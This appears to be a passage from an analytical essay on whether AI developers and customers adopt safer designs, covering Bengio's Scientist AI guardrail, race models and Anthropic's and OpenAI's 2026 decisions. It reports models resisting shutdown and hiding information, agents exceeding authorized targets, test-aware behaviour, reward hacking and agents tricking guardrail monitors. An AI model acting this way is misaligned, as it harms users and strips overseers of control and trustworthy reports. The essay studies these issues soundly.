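Bengio and colleagues therefore require that training use a fixed set of data and never reward an answer for what happens after its release. Developers may later add the bank's failure to the data for a new training run, but only as an ordinary record. The system can still predict that its own forecast would start a run on the bank. If "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true if published, separate code chooses between them by a rule people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

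That separate code also handles any actions, such as searching the web, and includes a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the answer. For example, releasing an answer might triple the odds of harm, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If the developers allow the odds to at most double, the system withholds the answer.

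### The July 2026 safety case

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than an agreed amount. In July 2026 they published a proof that limits the chance of training one by accident:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they sort all possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the best that anyone could give from the available data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

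They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 moments with each user. If each misjudgment had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues give that number only as an illustration. Their proof does not assume errors are independent, and in practice errors could be closely related. A predictor with a blind spot for slow manipulation would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1 in 100 predictors in a group had that blind spot, *R* would be at least 1 in 100.

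*C* is even more uncertain. Almost no network with random settings can write a sentence, yet training reliably produces networks that can, so being rare at the start is little protection against anything training favours. Bengio and colleagues argue that their method does not directly favour dangerous predictors, because it never rewards consequences. This is plausible, but nobody has measured *C*, and they acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

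The safety case also depends on the training data being free from deliberate distortion, and on the ideal predictor being safe behind its guardrail over the whole period of use. The second condition is harder to meet because small risks can build up. If each of 10,000 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.001, together they would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

Even if all these conditions hold, the safety case leaves out several dangers:

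- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- people who deliberately use the system to do harm;
- questions designed to trick it;
- several predictors affecting one another;
- agents built on top of the predictor.

An honest predictor can still make serious mistakes. One trained on the chemistry of 1930 might well have called CFCs safe. A network might also contain knowledge that it never expresses in words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that his approach does not fully solve this problem. He argues that the system may withhold what it knows but won't lie.

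LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The accuracy proofs describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They don't show how well Scientist AI would perform against an ordinary model that cost the same to train, so the size of the competitiveness gap is still unknown.

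### Whether it can learn without acting

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on LessWrong, applies much of Gwern's reasoning to the design. Its author expects Bengio's team to always lag behind laboratories that let their AI explore, and doubts that a system can discover causes without taking actions. Suppose patients who receive a certain drug die more often than others. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. More such records would not settle the question unless we already knew something about how doctors choose whom to treat.

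A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that such an AI would merely index human knowledge. But Scientist AI's data would also include the results of past experiments. A trial that assigned the drug at random would show whether it kills, even to a system that has never acted. The claim that a system can't learn about causes without acting is therefore too strong. Speed is a more reasonable concern, because the system would depend on other people's tests and on new training runs, while an agent could choose its next test immediately.

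The critic adds that a system without goals could still give dangerous advice. If a user asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an agent to do the research. The guardrail would have to detect that danger, and the user could ignore the warning and use another system.

### Checking other systems

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, the predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and the system would block the update if they seemed too harmful. *AI Safety* recommends combining these estimates with independent verification and other controls, so that safety does not depend on one model.

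A guardrail is a safety technology in Sandberg's sense, because the customer keeps using the agent. A guardrail is therefore easier to sell than a substitute, but it will not displace agents. It might lead companies to use agents for riskier work, as mine owners used the safety lamp to open more dangerous seams.

It may also be expensive, because checking the strongest agents could require a predictor of similar ability. When LawZero launched, Bengio said a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Recognizing a harmful plan may sometimes be easier than inventing one, but probably not when a capable agent is trying to hide it.

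### From a predictor to a safe agent

Bengio originally presented Scientist AI as an alternative to agents, and Infobae still described it that way in January 2026. In an interview recorded on 16 April, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that he had focused heavily on predictors without goals, whereas "what the world is demanding and building" is agents. So he planned to begin with the guardrail and then build a safe agent from the same predictor.

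The agent would choose an action by asking the predictor how likely each option is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose a company wants to free space on a full server. Deleting old log files has a 90 percent chance of freeing enough space and a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm. Deleting the backups has a 99 percent chance of working but a 5 percent chance of serious harm. If the limit on the chance of serious harm is 1 percent, the agent deletes the logs.

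This would make Scientist AI a closer substitute for the agents that companies already buy, but it would also make the predictor's honest mistakes more dangerous. If the predictor wrongly clears one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that considers 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass, and it may choose one if the harm comes from taking a shortcut to the goal. The July proof does not cover agents, which LawZero describes as a subject of current research.

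Bengio wants the same model to act as both agent and guardrail, so that the agent does not learn to trick a separate guardrail model. But the two would then share blind spots.

By November 2026 LawZero had changed its plans again. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explains that the summer's incidents made him expect serious trouble sooner, so his team moved to shorter-term goals. LawZero now wants to show that a different training method can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to earn its reward instead of doing the task. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

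### Money and test results

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. By Wiblin's interview in April 2026, it had raised about $35 million. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over US$200 million). LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing power in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

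Training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and even the full government grant would cover only a fraction of that. Bengio expects some savings because his method can reuse existing network designs and much of the same training data. He told 80,000 Hours that only the training objective and the way of processing the data have to change. But the new objective might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and no one has built a full-scale model to find out.

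No known test directly compares the capabilities of a Scientist AI and an ordinary model. LawZero has published experiments on whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could detect changes to their own internal signals. The models often did so perfectly, but the experiments did not test Bengio's training method. The July paper also leaves experiments on its main assumptions to future work.

Bengio believes Scientist AI could outperform current systems, because a model that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. To test this, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. The retrained models would lack the mathematical guarantees, but they could show fairly soon whether a model can become more honest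 without becoming less capable.

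## Whether AI developers and users switch to safer systems

Even if LawZero's small models prove as capable as ordinary ones, a company with billions of dollars would still have to decide to train a large one. Users choose later, and only among the systems that developers sell. Developers also watch each other much more closely than households buying stoves do. A laboratory that accepts a slower or weaker design may lose its customers to a rival, and if the rival's system then causes the harm, the laboratory's sacrifice will not have prevented it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warned that such competition could push companies to put profits before safety.

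### A race between two laboratories

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival, so if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

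Suppose Alpha has a capability of 0.9 and Beta 0.6, both teams know this, and *e* is 1. Alpha would like to take every precaution, but its score would then be −0.1. Beta could win with a safety level just under 0.7, and it prefers a 70 percent chance of success to certain defeat. Alpha therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.6. Beta gives up at that point, because it could match that score only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. Even with its large initial lead, Alpha wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

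In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 0.5, Alpha could choose a safety level of 0.6. With *e* at 0.3 or less, it could take every precaution and still win. A team that thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing has a low *e*, so the danger depends heavily on whether laboratories believe the risk is real and how much they fear a rival's success.

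Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. Dropping every precaution gains a team only one point, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the race. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
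| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 4, *e* = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Raising µ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk by about two-thirds or more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, which is a demanding standard for a safer substitute. Even a predictor that is completely safe with its guardrail in place would fail this standard if removing the guardrail made it much more useful.

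The model allows each team only one decision, but real laboratories release new systems every few months and react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. When the best AI exceeds this threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

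The companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, they hold back until safety catches up, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, so a company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of the threshold. Two companies level with each other and with the threshold then earn more by pacing together than by racing together if

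yearly risk > (1 − *g*) × *k*

where *k* is the growth rate of each company's profits when both race and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. If *k* is 20 percent a year and safety moves half as fast as racing companies, the risk has to exceed 10 percent a year. If safety moves 90 percent as fast, a risk above 2 percent is enough. Each company must also resist running ahead alone, and even safety progress close to full racing speed does not rule out a race. The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

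The two models have different implications for secrecy. In the older model, knowing a rival's capability often raises the risk, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The newer model seems closer to today's industry, where companies can change their plans after seeing what others release.

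*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three obstacles to slowing down: companies care less about the distant future, others bear part of the harm, and each company wants to win the race. A safer design would reduce the harm from racing, but companies would still have their other reasons to race.

### When developers spend a safety advance on performance

The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the performance, money or time that an AI developer gives up to make a system safer. Laboratories should be more willing to adopt a substitute with a low safety tax. But Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) argue in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* that breakthroughs in safety do not always lead to safer systems.

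Suppose each point of performance adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and a laboratory accepts a 10 percent risk to reach 50 points. Researchers then find a method that halves the risk per point.

| Situation | Performance | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 50 | 10% |
| After it, with performance unchanged | 50 | 5% |
| After it, with the laboratory accepting the same risk as before | 100 | 10% |
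| After it, if nobody can yet exceed 60 points | 60 | 6% |

In the third row, the laboratory uses the whole advance to increase performance. This is risk compensation, and the laboratory is under added pressure because a rival may do the same. The last row shows the limit of this effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that once further gains in performance become too expensive, any further advance in safety has to reduce the risk.

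Safety advances can therefore help most when developers are careless. A reckless laboratory already at the 60-point limit could not go faster, so the new method would cut its risk from 12 to 6 percent. The more careful laboratory at 50 points would use part of the advance to speed up, so its risk would fall only from 10 to 6 percent. However, some safety research also makes higher performance possible, which may raise the limit. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model ignores such research.

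A government might instead make computing power cheaper for laboratories so that they can afford both safety and performance. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a model in which developers divide their spending between the two. The full paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), finds that cheaper computing makes the race safer or more dangerous depending on whether it increases safety or performance faster.

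The paper also finds that subsidizing the developer that worries less about a disaster is often better. If the more careful developer gets the money, its rival may cut precautions to keep up. The careful developer would cut fewer if its rival got the money. This result assumes that developers value safety only because they would lose their returns in a disaster. A laboratory that cared about safety for its own sake might spend the subsidy very differently.

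### Why the leading laboratories have not tried Bengio's recipe

A laboratory's decision to adopt a safety measure may not depend only on the safety tax, which is the usefulness lost by adopting it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this loss as an important predictor of whether a measure is politically feasible, but possibly not the main one.

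Bengio gives a similar explanation for the lack of interest in Scientist AI. In the April 2026 interview, Wiblin objected that if the design were more capable, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that they probably did not understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that leading companies could afford to try it but focused entirely on small improvements to their current recipe because they were so worried about falling behind.

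The first part of his answer has weakened since he published the safety case in July, although a laboratory would probably want evidence that the design is capable before moving staff to it.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might be more willing to try the new recipe. In a hypothetical case, the recipe has a 10 percent chance of working very well, and trying it takes a fifth of a company's staff.

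| Company | Chance of leading if it keeps to the old recipe | If the new recipe fails | If it works | Overall chance if it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current leader | 60% | 50% | 90% | 54% |
| Company far behind | 5% | 4% | 50% | 8.6% |

With these invented numbers, the attempt hurts the leader and helps the company that is behind. Bengio called the idea plausible, though neither man named a company that might do it. Middle-sized countries are in a similar position, and Bengio thinks some, such as Canada and the United Kingdom, could overtake the leading laboratories by specializing in safety. Canada and Germany have taken a small step in that direction by supporting LawZero.

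A company that is behind can also gamble by dropping precautions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a racing game. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. This risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

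The results did not support either of the researchers' predictions, which were that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. In further analysis of the data from 338 players, the researchers found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high after the opponent had done so.

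The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Among players who had both just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This difference was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. The game also left out the danger that a reckless laboratory poses to other people, since a player who chose Unsafe risked only her own winnings.

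### InstructGPT

OpenAI provides the best early example of a more controllable AI winning on its merits. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, continued whatever text it received, so a request for a summary might produce more requests. In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers like those they ranked highly.

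Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version of InstructGPT, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. The drawback was lower accuracy on some standard language tests, but OpenAI found a way to recover much of the loss.

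*U* was positive in the buyer's calculation because customers wanted a model that did what they asked. But because the model followed instructions, it was also more offensive than GPT-3 when people told it to be offensive.

InstructGPT was also a modified GPT-3 rather than a design based on a different principle, so it fits better among safety technologies than among substitutes. Later that year, OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT, whose popularity set off a rush of investment in AI. Bengio now blames flattery and deception partly on this kind of training, which teaches a model to give answers that people like. InstructGPT is good evidence that developers quickly adopt a safety improvement that customers enjoy. But it also helped AI spread, so it is weak evidence that the improvement made AI as a whole less dangerous.

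### Anthropic's pledges and its revenue

Anthropic has made safety central to its reputation. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This closely fits the race model, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the change. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third. But these figures don't show whether keeping the pledge would have cost Anthropic anything, because the company never had to carry out the pause. Most customers may not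 have known the pledge existed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the company's stock-market filing as a promise to do only one part of this alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The filing makes slowing down conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same. Mowshowitz says the filing also puts AI that helps build its successors at the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI.

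Anthropic gives up some money. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that it limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, possibly losing near-term revenue. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, adds that customers who broke its policies brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue from January to September, until Anthropic cut them off in August. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. A company's policies can cover more than safety, so Anthropic may have given up part of this money for other reasons.

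According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Amodei believes Anthropic has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". The company's growth supports this claim for precautions that cost a few percent of revenue, but a long pause would be a much harder test. Observer reports that Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, almost all of it for computing and related infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $67 billion a year. It had about $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public, so it could survive a pause, but its investors would notice. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to ask whether the people who can stop a release would keep that power after the company missed a revenue target.

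Anthropic has more freedom than most public companies because its founders and a trust that elects most of its board can overrule ordinary shareholders. Employees are another check, according to NDTV Profit, because those who joined for the safety mission might lose trust in management if the company fell short of it. Neither protection depends on customers wanting a safer product.

### The model that OpenAI held back

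In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

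This is evidence that a leading laboratory will delay a product because of the way the product behaves, even when a strong rival is about to go public. But the delay was short, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. OpenAI also replaced the withheld model with another agent of the same general kind.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. An agent that goes beyond its instructions might delete a customer's files or send an email that nobody approved, so part of the harm falls on the buyer. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the September model, OpenAI promotes the model's adherence to instructions by telling customers they can delegate with more confidence. In a test that OpenAI designed after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra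 never did.

OpenAI ran that test itself, and within weeks it was holding back the next Astra because of the same kind of behaviour. A perfect score on one test therefore gives little assurance about the next version or about situations the test did not cover. Bengio told CBS News that present training is like rewarding drivers for arriving early and then placing speed detectors along the road, so that drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

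OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, alongside the new Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives these prices per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and OpenAI's own risk ratings:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Price of input | $8 | $2 |
| Price of output | $40 | $10 |
| Cybersecurity risk | Critical | Critical |
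| Biological and chemical risk | High | High |
| Ability to speed up AI development | High | Not rated high |

Someone who buys Sol to save money also gets a model that OpenAI considers less dangerous on one measure. If many customers chose it over Astra, its lower price would have drawn them to a somewhat safer product. But Sol has the same critical rating as Astra for cyberattacks, and cheaper access could lead to far more use of a system with that rating.

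Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that slowing down would make sense, yet Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. Each may have wanted the whole industry to slow down but not to be the only company that did, as the race models would predict.

### What users say and what they buy

Polls usually find strong support for safer AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question was about rules that would bind every company, not about whether respondents would use a worse chatbot while everyone else used a better one. Someone can sincerely support such rules and still buy the most capable model.

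Experiments come closer to a purchase by making people give something up. People choose between versions of a product with different features and prices, and researchers estimate from many such choices how much each feature is worth to them. Pascal König and colleagues did this with personal AI assistants in Germany in 2022. People would pay more for an assistant that could explain itself but not for one that used less energy. This fits the pattern in stoves and matches, because an explanation helps the user, while most of the damage from energy use falls on others. But the choices were hypothetical, and neither feature would prevent an AI disaster.

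Customers choose AI systems for their price and abilities at least as much as for the company's reputation. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a business payments company, showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped, but so did Claude Code, its popular programming agent. Grandhi reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which suggests that customers mainly pay for the newest abilities.

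Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent that quarter, after more than doubling in each of the previous two. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though some people also point to the season. If customers chose Claude mainly for Anthropic's reputation for safety, a better rival model should have mattered less.

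Business customers can also leave easily because many have no long-term contract. Axios quotes Matt Rogers, head of the home-appliance company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". A safer system could therefore gain customers quickly if it were better or cheaper, but it could also lose them quickly if that changed.

Ordinary users have reacted to at least one public dispute. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and the US Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The chart reflects recent downloads, so it can't show how many people stopped using another chatbot or were still using Claude months later. Many may have kept using both, just as some smokers also vape.

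People who downloaded Claude for this reason were rewarding the company's conduct. The model itself was no safer than the week before. NDTV Profit reports that in Anthropic's own tests, some models tried to resist shutdown or hide information, and some behaved differently when they seemed to recognize a test. If the developer has trouble measuring how safe its model is, customers have little besides the company's reputation to judge it by. A rival with a safer design but no reputation would struggle to attract them.

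A safer design is more likely to attract customers who would bear the losses from an agent's mistakes themselves. A bank could lose money and face lawsuits if an agent altered its records without permission, so *H* is large, and the bank can check its own logs to see how often an agent oversteps. The bank has much less reason to pay for protection against an agent that helps a stranger attack a hospital.
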